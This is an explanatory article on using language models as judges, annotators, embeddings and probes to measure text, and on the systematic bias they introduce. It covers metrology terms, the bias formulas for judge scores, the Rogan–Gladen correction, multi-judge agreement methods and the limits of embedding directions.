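# Language models as measuring instruments for text and data, and the bias they bring

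## What it means to measure text with a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers and companies now use these models to measure other text. They use them to grade chatbots' answers, label posts as offensive or harmless, score the quality of web pages before another model trains on them, and count what appears more often in one collection of documents than in another. Each of these jobs produces a number. What the model learned from its particular training data can push that number consistently up or consistently down, and measuring more text does not remove this bias.

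Suppose a team puts 1,000 questions to a chatbot and has a second model, the judge, mark the answers. The judge marks 660 of them correct, so the team reports an accuracy of 66%. People marking the same answers would have found 600 correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses illustrative error rates that would produce this gap, with a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Such a judge passes 540 of the 600 correct answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, or 660 in total.

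The judge agrees with the human markers on 820 of 1,000 answers. It passes 120 answers that it should fail and fails 60 that it should pass, so its pass rate is six percentage points too high.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for this kind of problem. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, maintains them. Most of them can be explained with the example of a kitchen scale that reads 2 kg too high.

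The scale shows about 3 kg for a 1 kg bag of flour. The *measurand* is the quantity one intends to measure, here the mass of the flour. JCGM's entry *measurand* includes a warning that the quantity actually measured may be different. For example, a voltmeter that draws current lowers the voltage of the battery under test. For the team with the chatbot, the measurand is the share of answers that are correct, but they have counted the share that the second model marks correct.

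Error is the reading minus the true value, so a scale that shows about 3 kg for a 1 kg bag of flour has an error of about +2 kg. If you weigh the bag several times, the display might show 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0. JCGM defines *systematic error* as the part that stays constant over repeated measurements or varies predictably, and *random error* as the part that varies unpredictably. It notes that the long-run average of random error is generally assumed to be zero, which is why averaging reduces it. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n kg, or about 3 grams for a thousand readings. That average would be within a few grams of 3 kg, still about 2 kg more than the flour weighs.

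The same thing happens to the 66%. The usual 95% interval around it would run from about 57% to 75% if the team had marked 100 answers, from 63% to 69% for 1,000, and from 65.7% to 66.3% for 100,000. Marking more answers narrows the interval around the wrong number, so only the interval from the smallest sample contains the true 60%.

*Calibration* means comparing the instrument with a reference to learn its error. If the scale shows 3 kg for a trusted 1 kg weight, its error is +2 kg. The *correction* is the error with its sign reversed, −2 kg, which one adds to later readings. Calibration doesn't change the scale. Turning a screw until the empty scale shows zero is *adjustment*, and JCGM's entry *adjustment of a measuring system* says that one must usually calibrate again afterwards. Machine-learning papers also use "calibrated" in a different sense, for a model whose stated probabilities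 match how often it is right.

People who work with language models often confuse adjusting an instrument with measuring its error. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading social science journals and found 27 that used a prompted language model to produce measurements, for 50 tasks in all. For nine of those tasks, the researchers had refined the prompt by informal trial and error against reference data such as human labels. This kind of adjustment may well improve the instrument, but it doesn't reveal the error that remains, and any error rates measured before the last rewording apply only to an earlier version of the instrument.

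A correction is never exact, because nobody knows the error exactly. *Words and concepts in Metrology*, a glossary from RISE, Sweden's national metrology institute, defines *measurement uncertainty* as the interval around the measured value within which the true value probably lies. For a corrected judge score, the uncertainty has to account for both the limited number of answers and the limited knowledge of how often the judge errs.

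An *influence quantity* changes the reading without changing what is being measured. The example in JCGM's entry for the term is the temperature of a micrometer used to measure a rod's length, not the temperature of the rod itself. When a language model compares two answers, their order is an influence quantity, and so is their length if it is irrelevant to what the team wants to know.

We can trust the 1 kg weight because somebody compared it with a better weight, which somebody had compared with a better one still, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram. *Traceability*, in JCGM's entry *metrological traceability*, means that a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty" links a result to its reference. Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) stress in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* that even with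 an unbroken chain, the accumulated uncertainty may be too large for the purpose.

A judge model's marks are usually checked against a sample of human marks, which are not themselves checked against anything else. Lee and colleagues define true accuracy as the share of answers that humans judge correct, and assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. The kilogram was once defined in a similar way. Until 2019, according to RISE, it was a particular metal object in Paris, which by definition weighed exactly 1 kg even if air pollution affected it.

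Strictly speaking, judging whether an answer is correct is not *measurement* under the third edition of the vocabulary. "Correct" and "offensive" are categories without a magnitude, and JCGM's entry *measurement* excludes such properties but allows the counting of things. On that reading, the judge classifies each answer, and the measurement is the count. The vocabulary is becoming easier to apply to language models. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), has a new chapter on assigning things to categories, with its own entries for calibration, uncertainty and traceability. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) report that its working group on uncertainty held a workshop on artificial intelligence in November 2025, and that one conclusion was that uncertainty is relevant in AI classification.

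### The kinds of instrument

When a language model is used to measure text, the instrument is the whole set-up: the model and its version, the prompt or probe, the settings, and the rule that turns the output into a number. Changing any of these creates a different instrument with a different error. *Reliability without Validity*, a 2026 evaluation of judge models, warns that models hosted by a provider drift as the provider updates them, sometimes silently.

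The most common instrument is a prompted model, which this literature calls a judge when it grades or compares and an annotator when it labels. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists the inputs as the item, the criteria, the type of evaluation (score one item, compare two, or rank a list) and sometimes a reference answer. The model outputs text containing a score, a label or a ranking. Different types of evaluation do not always give consistent results. For example, a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, but not choose A when it compares the two side by side.

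Training influences a prompted model's judgments in several ways. Desai and colleagues quote one prompt that consists of the question "Is the following post offensive?" and a request for a 1 or a 0, with no definition of "offensive". The researchers behind 29 of the 50 tasks likewise gave only a word or short phrase for the concept they wanted to measure. The model then relies on whatever definition it absorbed in training. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that even prompts with equivalent meanings can produce significantly different labels, mainly in interpretive tasks.

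After the initial training on raw text, developers also train models to follow instructions and match people's preferences. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) treats this later training as another source of bias, and examines whether annotators apply the label "harmful" too often or too rarely. Either error shifts the estimate of how much harmful text there is. The same training can make a model refuse to answer. Desai and colleagues describe one paper that discarded posts that had triggered a content filter, and another that resampled the model until it gave a number. If the posts that trigger refusals differ from the rest, discarding them biases the result. Few readers could check for this, since only 4 of the 27 papers reported how they converted the model's text into a number.

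An *embedding* turns a word or a document into a list of numbers, without any question or answer. The list, often several hundred numbers long, can be treated as a position in space, and texts used in similar ways end up near each other. To get a single measurement, the researcher adds a rule, such as calculating how much closer a word is to "she" than to "he". The older, *static* embeddings give each word one fixed position, so they don't distinguish between its senses. *Contextual* embeddings, which come from the same kind of network as today's chatbots, give a word a new position in each sentence.

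Developers build language models for prediction and search. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) argues that this is a different aim from measuring well. In contextual embeddings, word frequency, capital letters, punctuation and the way the software splits words into pieces can affect which texts lie close together more than meaning does. Users must also choose one of the network's many layers, each with a different mixture of information about spelling, grammar and meaning, and they have little basis for the choice. The paper is an argued review without new data, but it draws these problems from a fair amount of earlier work.

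Researchers can also measure a text using a *reader model*'s activations, the long list of numbers the model computes at every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes the text. They train a *probe*, a small classifier that is often a weighted sum, on activations from labelled examples. The probe then gives a score for one property, such as whether the text is in a legal style. The labelled examples can bias the probe, and so can other features that happen to accompany the property in those examples. If all the legal examples were long, the probe may be detecting length.

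A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is trained without labelled examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of its use as a measuring tool. From the activations x at a token, the SAE computes a longer list a = σ(Wx + b), where σ is a simple nonlinear function and W and b are learned numbers. It is trained to rebuild x from a, with a penalty that keeps most entries of a at or near zero. As a result, single entries, called features, tend to correspond to single ideas, so that one is active on mentions of dogs and another on sarcasm. For each document, Jiang and colleagues take the highest value each feature reaches on any token and reduce it to present or absent. They can then compare two datasets by the share of documents in each that contain a given feature.

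Their particular set-up shows how many places there are for training to get in:

- The reader model is Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, and a distinction that Llama does not represent cannot become a feature.
- The SAE learned its features from a collection of a million chatbot conversations, which are not much like court records or nineteenth-century novels.
- Another language model wrote the name of each feature after seeing ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not, and a name can be too broad or simply wrong.
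- The SAE has 65,536 features, but Jiang and colleagues found names for only 61,521. They suggest that Goodfire, the company that made it, may account for the drop by having removed "a significant portion of harmful features".

If that last guess is right, this instrument can't measure some of the features that someone screening a dataset for harmful content would want to check. A feature that nobody can look up gives no reading, and in a table of results a missing reading is easy to mistake for zero.

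The *likelihood* of a text is a simpler quantity, computed from the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. Researchers usually report *perplexity*, the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. A text of two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 has a total probability of 1/16, a geometric mean of 1/4 and a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity means that the text was easy for the model to predict, and people use it as a sign that the text is fluent, good or machine-written. This measure directly favors text that resembles the model's training data, so good prose in a dialect that was rare in that data will get a high perplexity. Most of the providers studied in *Reliability without Validity* don't expose token probabilities, so measuring perplexity often requires running a model oneself.

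A large model is too expensive to run over billions of web pages, so developers have it grade a sample, then train a *small classifier* to predict those grades from a page's text. The classifier partly averages out random errors in the large model's grades, but it learns the consistent ones, such as a tendency to grade anything that reads like a textbook too high. It also makes errors of its own on pages unlike those in the sample.

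### From word embeddings to MT-Bench

Social scientists were using word embeddings as measuring instruments before chatbots built on large language models became common. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues, in 2016, with comparing how close a word is to "she" and to "he". *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) used embeddings trained on a century of text to measure stereotypes in the United States, and reported that some had weakened over time while others had grown. Later studies used similar methods to trace the cultural meaning of social class and of being overweight.

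The systematic study of prompted judges began with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared them with people. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, from creative writing to mathematics. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result made model judges much more respectable, and researchers were still testing judges on MT-Bench in 2026.

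The same paper documented the errors. Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. This was a hard test, since both answers came from the same model and even people could not always tell them apart. They also padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, GPT-4 only 9%. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favor its own, and there were too few data to establish whether judges show self-preference. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current judges, but judges still combine high agreement with errors that lean one way, as in the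 case of the 66%.

### Bias in the instrument and bias in the data

The word "bias" has two meanings here. In metrology, JCGM define it as an estimate of systematic error, a fault of the instrument. When people call a body of text biased, they mean that the text itself contains a slant, for example that it pairs "nurse" with "she" far more often than with "he". For someone studying stereotypes, that slant is the measurand, so a good instrument should return a high number for a very biased corpus.

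A high reading can come from the text or from a bias in the model, just as a display of 3 kg can come from a heavy bag or a bad scale. For instance, Jiang and colleagues ran their SAE over 5,000 internet comments and found that features for offensive language tended to occur together with features for race, gender and religion. They take this as evidence of bias in the comments, and they may well be right, since people do insult each other in those terms. But the reader model might also have learned to associate the mere mention of some groups with insults, so a polite comment about religion could activate both features. Jiang and colleagues checked the correlations using a language model as a judge, which confirmed most of them. This check rules out some mistakes, such as badly named features, but it is weaker against a learned association because the judge may well have learned the same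 one from similar web text.

Static word embeddings are even harder to separate from the text they measure, because researchers often train them on the corpus they want to study. They do this so that a stereotype in the text should show up as a direction in the embedding space. But the training procedure introduces patterns of its own. To isolate these, *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) randomly shuffled the words of Wikipedia five times. Shuffling removes any meaningful association between a word and "he" or "she", but the embedding measure still found a gender bias. With both standard training methods tested, more frequent words leaned more male on average, and the effect was large for words with a frequency above roughly 10,000. A simpler measure, based on counting which words occur together, showed no clear trend of this kind.

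The whole trend in the shuffled text comes from the instrument. In the real Wikipedia, the same artefact is presumably added to whatever associations the articles contain, so each word's score reflects both. This matters particularly for historical work, because if a job title becomes more common in print from one decade to the next, its gender score can change even if nobody has changed how they write about the people who hold it.

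## What bias does to a score, and why the scores alone cannot reveal it

A judge that answers yes or no can make two kinds of mistake, and its raw score depends on how often it makes each. Write θ for the true share of correct answers. The judge's *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Out of all answers, it rightly passes θ·q₁ and wrongly passes (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), so on average its raw score is

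p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = Jθ + (1 − q₀), where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1 is *Youden's J*. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are independent of the truth.

The judge in the 66% example has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, so J = 0.6 and p = 0.6θ + 0.3. A system that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 66%. As Lee and colleagues show, the bias changes sign at a true share of 75%, where the judge wrongly passes 7.5% of all answers and wrongly fails another 7.5%. Above that point the judge is too harsh. A system that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, and a perfect system scores 90%. A system that is never right still scores 30%. Whether this judge is lenient or strict overall therefore depends on the system it grades, because a stronger system produces fewer wrong answers for it to pass and more right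 answers for it to fail.

Even a good judge can badly miscount rare content. Suppose 1% of the posts in a collection are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It correctly flags 0.9% of all posts and wrongly flags about 5%, so the measured share is nearly six times the true share. If the true share doubles to 2%, the measured share rises only from just under 6% to 6.7%.

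### Comparing two systems

One might hope that the bias cancels when the same judge grades two systems, A and B. Only part of it does. Subtracting one raw score from the other removes the constant 1 − q₀ and leaves

p_A − p_B = J(θ_A − θ_B).

With J = 0.6, an improvement from 50% to 60% looks like a gain of 6 points. If J is positive and the judge errs equally often on both systems' answers, the better system still scores higher on average, but its lead is 40% too small. The random error does not shrink with the lead, so a team would need about 2.6 times as many answers as with perfect marks to tell these two systems apart with the same confidence (assuming each system answers its own random sample of questions).

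J can be much lower than 0.6. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B to judge how two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to judge whether it led to the correct one. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the judge, the subject and the model being judged. When J is 0.09, a real gain of 10 points raises the measured score by less than one point.

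The formula for the difference also assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both systems. Suppose A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, and the judge's specificity is 0.7 on A's wrong answers but only 0.5 on B's, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more confident. A still scores 66%, but B scores 70%.

Fiedler found a reversal like this in biology. Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen 2.5 on 71.8%, but the judge, Mistral Large, gave them raw scores of 69.9% and 82.6%, turning Gemma's true lead of about 5 points into a deficit of about 13. In the calibration data, the judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. Some of this gap may exist because the judge and the reference label measured different things. The judge had to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the label recorded only whether the model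 had picked the right letter. If Gemma often reached the right letter through bad reasoning, some of the judge's rejections were justified. Still, anyone who took the raw scores as accuracy would have chosen the less accurate model.

A raw comparison can also be right by accident. In law, with Mistral Large again as the judge, the true gap between the models was 2.6 points and the raw gap was 2.5. But J was only 0.14 for Gemma and 0.18 for Qwen, so if the judge's error rates had been equal for both models, the gap should have shrunk to less than half a point. Instead, the judge overstated both models' accuracy by nearly the same amount, which Fiedler attributes to luck.

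A judge's error rate can differ between systems even when it cannot identify which system it is grading, because systems produce different material. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled recordings of AI agents working on websites. For the three judges in that analysis, sensitivity (the share of real successes that a judge marked as successes) was between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of the recordings and between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they do not claim that length is the cause (long recordings may simply come from harder tasks). But if these figures are roughly right, an agent that tends to succeed slowly would lose credit for more than half of its successes.

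### One reading, three unknowns

A team that has only the judge's 66% knows p, but not θ, q₁ or q₀. Many combinations fit:

| True share correct | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 66% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 66% |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 66% |
| 66% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66% |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 66% |

Every row would still fit if the judge graded another million answers.

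Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a much more general version of this. For each item, their data can be the full record of yes and no answers from any number of models to any number of prompts. Let P be the distribution of these records. The models could produce records with distribution P both on items where the true answer is yes and on items where it is no. If θ is the share of items where the true answer is yes, the overall distribution is then θP + (1 − θ)P = P, whatever θ is. So every true share from 0 to 100% fits the data perfectly.

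In this imagined case the models' answers carry no information about the truth. Nobody who has used a recent model would believe that, but the proof shows that the evidence against it has to come from outside the unlabelled scores, for example from people checking a sample. Assuming that true-yes items get at least as many yes votes on average as the others doesn't rule the case out, because a useless panel gives both groups the same average. Chen and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, any method whose intervals contain the true share at least 95% of the time must return the whole range from 0 to 100% in at least 90% of samples.

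Even rough outside knowledge of the judge's error rates helps a lot. Suppose labelled answers show that the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.8 and its specificity at least 0.6. By Chen and colleagues' bounds, a measured share of 66% then means that the true share is between 43% and 83%. Knowing the two error rates exactly would allow a correction to a single figure.

Taking the majority verdict from repeated calls to the same judge does not replace this knowledge. If the judge accepts a particular wrong answer on 70% of calls, the majority of three independent calls accepts it 78% of the time. Ameur and colleagues point out that majority voting moves the judge's accuracy on each item further from 50%, whether it started above or below, so the overall bias can grow or shrink.

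### What agreement between judges can reveal

Using several different judges gives a team more information, because it can count how often each combination of verdicts occurs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method for using this information. Its purpose was to estimate how often different observers make mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true facts. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each observer's error rates by assuming the guess is right. It then uses those error rates to weight the observers and improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

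The usual condition for this to work is *conditional independence*. Among the correct answers, one judge's mistake must not change the probability that another judge is mistaken, and the same must hold among the wrong answers. Under that condition, k judges have 2k + 1 unknowns (two error rates each, plus the true share of correct answers), and their verdicts supply 2ᵏ − 1 independent frequencies. Two judges supply only three frequencies for five unknowns, so at least three judges are needed, which gives seven frequencies for seven unknowns.

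Ameur and colleagues give a short proof that three are enough. Suppose three judges, each with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, grade answers of which 60% are correct. Each passes 66%. If their verdicts were unrelated, any two of them would both pass 0.66² = 43.6% of the answers, but they actually both pass 52.2%. The excess, 0.0864, is their covariance c. In general the covariance of judges 1 and 2 is c₁₂ = vJ₁J₂, where v = θ(1 − θ). There is also a three-way version, the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own pass rates. It is T = v(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃, or −0.0104 in this example. Dividing the square of T by the three covariances removes every J:

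T² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / v = 1/v − 4.

The ratio here is 0.167, so v = 0.24 and θ must be 0.6 or 0.4. Since T is negative, θ is above one half, so it is 0.6. J² = 0.0864/0.24 = 0.36, so J = 0.6. From these values and the pass rate of 66%, the team recovers the specificity of 0.7 and the sensitivity of 0.9, having used no human labels.

Choosing 0.6 over 0.4 requires assuming that every judge does better than chance. If only 40% of the answers were correct and all three judges were systematically backwards, the verdicts would look the same.

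The statisticians Hui and Walter found a method that needs only two tests. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its conditions. The two populations tested must have different true shares, each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the errors must be conditionally independent. Applying both tests to each population then gives three frequencies per population, or six in total, to match the six unknowns. A team could try this by running two judges over answers to easy questions and answers to hard ones. But a judge probably makes more mistakes on the hard questions, so its error rates would differ between the two sets.

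Tests of the method have had mixed results. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied it to two classifiers on a breast cancer dataset. For one classifier, the estimated error rates were within about 0.03 of the real ones. The estimated shares, which are usually what people want, were much less accurate. They were 82% for a group where the true share was 64%, and 3.5% for a group where it was 12%. The results can also depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Hartnack, Nathues and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, used a related model on 239 pig samples, with a laboratory culture and a genetic test for the same infection. When they assumed that the culture never gives a false positive, the genetic test's estimated sensitivity was 73%. When they dropped that assumption, it was 83%, with an interval from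 67% to 99%.

The main obstacle for language models is the assumption of conditional independence. Medical statisticians already worry about it when two tests work in a similar way. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does not treat two ELISA tests as independent, because both measure the same biological process. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that tests can also fail together because some cases are harder to detect than others. Several judges could likewise miss the same subtle mistakes in a chatbot's answer.

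Language models have more in common than most pairs of medical tests. Chen and colleagues list shared training text, benchmarks, synthetic data, alignment methods and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. They conclude that the Dawid–Skene method cannot be used for such models. Measured correlations support this conclusion. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven developers provided about as much information as two independent judges.

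In an extreme case, the three judges are copies of a single model with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, so they always agree. Each covariance is now 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244, and T is −0.0718. The same equations give J = 1 and θ = 0.66, so the team would conclude that it has three perfect judges and that 66% of the answers are correct.

In a more realistic case, three models have all learned to treat fluent answers as correct, and they make independent errors in recognizing fluency. Their verdicts are independent given fluency, so the equations hold but return the share of fluent answers rather than correct ones. The method finds whatever property the judges have in common, and the votes alone don't show whether that property is correctness. Adding judges can help detect some kinds of dependence. Four judges supply 15 frequencies for 9 unknowns, so the model may visibly fail to fit. But it would fit the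 votes of the fluency judges however many there were.

Milder dependence among the judges' errors does less harm. When Ameur and colleagues increased the shared errors in a simulation, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from just under 1 percentage point to 3.4 points. They suggest using a panel of judges as a sensitivity check and random human audits for the main estimate, which seems about right.

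### Directions in an embedding

Researchers who measure hostility or novelty by a text's position in an embedding face a similar problem, because they have to know which direction represents the quantity they want. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that unlabelled text cannot identify that direction. They treat each document as the product of a wanted quantity c, such as hostility, and nuisance quantities z, such as topic, length and style. A generator G turns the hidden values h = (c, z) into text, and the encoder tries to recover those values from the text.

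Their proof assumes that the hidden values h follow a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread in every direction and no correlations, so a plot of many documents would be a round cloud. Under any rotation R, the rotated values Rh form the same cloud. A new generator G′ that undoes the rotation and then applies G turns Rh into the same document that G makes from h. The collection of texts therefore has two descriptions, one whose first coordinate is hostility and one whose first coordinate is a blend of hostility and nuisance. Both give every text the same probability, so training that rewards only a good fit to the texts does not favor either.

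Suppose two numbers describe each text, its hostility c and its amount of slang z. Text A is hostile and contains no slang, at (2, 0), and text B is friendly and full of slang, at (0, 2). The rotation that turns (c, z) into (0.6c + 0.8z, −0.8c + 0.6z) moves A to (1.2, −1.6) and B to (1.6, 1.2). Anyone who reads the first coordinate as hostility will now rate the friendly text as more hostile than the hostile one.

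However, rotation does not change distances or angles. A and B are √8 apart both before and after. So the proof counts against interpreting a single coordinate, but not against measures that use the distance between two texts' vectors or the cosine of the angle between them (*cosine similarity*).

For those measures Li and colleagues have a separate argument. They grant the encoder a perfect separation, with c and z in different coordinates, and expand the formula for two documents:

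cos(e₁, e₂) = (c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / (√(|c₁|² + |z₁|²) × √(|c₂|² + |z₂|²)).

The wanted part is c₁·c₂ and the nuisance part is z₁·z₂. If z is much larger than c, the nuisance part dominates the result. Li and colleagues give the example of measuring a scientific paper's novelty by its distance from earlier work, where a shared topic can account for most of the similarity.

Suppose a paper has two coordinates, the first for its main idea and the second for its topic. An existing paper is at (1, 3). A new paper at (−1, 3) proposes the opposite idea on the same topic, and another at (1, −3) reuses the old idea on a different topic. The cosine with the existing paper is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8 for the opposite idea and (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8 for the reused one. Comparing only the ideas would give −1 and 1. If novelty is one minus the cosine, the opposite idea gets 0.2 and the reused idea gets 1.8, so the reused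 idea is wrongly scored as more novel. Squared distance has the same flaw, with values of 4 and 36.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any encoder, though how much it matters depends on the size of the nuisance part. If the directions for c and z are not at right angles, mixed terms make the result even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues add that cosine might be the wrong function even for a perfectly isolated c. For instance, cosine is symmetric, but a paper can be novel relative to its predecessor without the predecessor being novel relative to it.

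### How far the rotation argument reaches

Li and colleagues conclude from the rotation proof that any measure computed from an embedding mixes signal with noise. They treat this as a fact about the embeddings people actually use, which is more than the proof supports.

The argument relies heavily on the cloud being round. If two independent hidden values are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cloud is a square, and a rotated square looks different from the original. When the observed data are weighted sums of independent hidden values, at most one of them Gaussian, a standard method, independent component analysis, can find the original directions without labels, though not their names, signs or scale. That guarantee does not hold for nonlinear generators in general, and writing is surely not a weighted sum, so non-round data weaken the argument without refuting it.

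Most text encoders also learn differently from a Gaussian model fitted to documents. Many sentence encoders learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and the choice of pairs favors some distinctions over others. The network's design and the training procedure also favor some solutions. The proof shows that an encoder isn't guaranteed to have a direction that represents hostility and nothing else, but experiments can test whether a particular trained encoder has one.

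Labels make it possible to recover the true values, because rotating the cloud loses no information. In the example with slang, 0.6 times the first rotated coordinate minus 0.8 times the second gives 2 for A and 0 for B, which are their true hostility values. Knowing those two values is enough to find the weights. A supervised probe finds its weights from labels in the same way, but in hundreds of dimensions and with many more labels, so the rotation proof does not apply to it.

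A worked example from Li and colleagues' proposed validation protocol illustrates this. They trained a gratitude classifier on sentence embeddings of human-labelled comments from the GoEmotions dataset. Across eight versions of the set-up, it ranked a random grateful comment above a random other comment 94% to 97% of the time. But it also classified an insult that opened with "thank you" as grateful, so it had apparently learned something closer to the vocabulary of thanks than to gratitude.

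They also reject the idea that larger models will solve the problem, arguing that a perfect encoder preserves everything in the text, including the nuisance. This is a good argument when the measure is cosine similarity over the whole embedding, but an encoder that preserves everything is what one would want for a probe with good labels.

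## Correcting a judge's scores with a human-labelled sample

The raw-score formula, p = Jθ + (1 − q₀), turns a true share θ into the score that a judge will give on average. A team that has estimated the judge's error rates can run it backwards:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1).

The hats mark estimates, and the estimate of J is the denominator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction, now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

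Suppose the judge passes 66% of 2,000 answers. People have labelled 200 other answers, 100 as correct and 100 as wrong. The judge passed 90 of the correct ones and failed 70 of the wrong ones, so q̂₁ = 0.9 and q̂₀ = 0.7. The corrected score is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60. The numerator subtracts the 30% that this judge would pass even if every answer were wrong, and the division rescales the result so that a set of entirely correct answers would score 1.

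The division also stretches the random error. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled answers that are wrong and correct. The three terms in the brackets work out as follows:

| Source of random error | Term | Share of the variance |
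| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 answers graded by the judge | 0.000112 | 14.5% |
| 100 labelled wrong answers | 0.000336 | 43.5% |
| 100 labelled correct answers | 0.000324 | 42.0% |

They add up to 0.000772. Dividing by J² = 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00214, and so a standard error of 0.046. The simple 95% interval is therefore 0.60 ± 0.09, or 51% to 69%. The usual interval around the raw score, 64% to 68%, is less than a quarter as wide but does not contain the true value.

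About 85% of the variance comes from the 200 human calibration labels. Having the judge grade a million more answers would only shrink the interval to ±0.084, while doubling the human labels to 400 would shrink it to ±0.069.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly more careful interval, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate estimate and shifts the centre a little. They simulated a judge with these same error rates, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labels. Whatever the true share, the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true share. They also tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The intervals for six models' win rates contained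 the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

If the team had instead ignored the judge and had people label 200 answers drawn at random from the ones it wants to measure, the interval would have been ±0.068. In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore worse than not using a judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be at least about 0.85 for the correction to be better, and 0.85 is enough only when close to half of the answers are correct. At 0.9, the correction is better than human labels alone when between about 17% and 83% of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those closer to the threshold. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

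### Counting something rare

Suppose 2% of the posts in a collection are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97. It rightly flags 1.9% of all posts and wrongly flags 2.9%, so the raw share is 4.8%. Correcting with the true error rates gives 2%. If the team instead estimates the specificity at 0.98, the corrected share is 3.1%. An estimate of 0.96 gives 0.9%, and an estimate of 0.95 gives a share slightly below zero.

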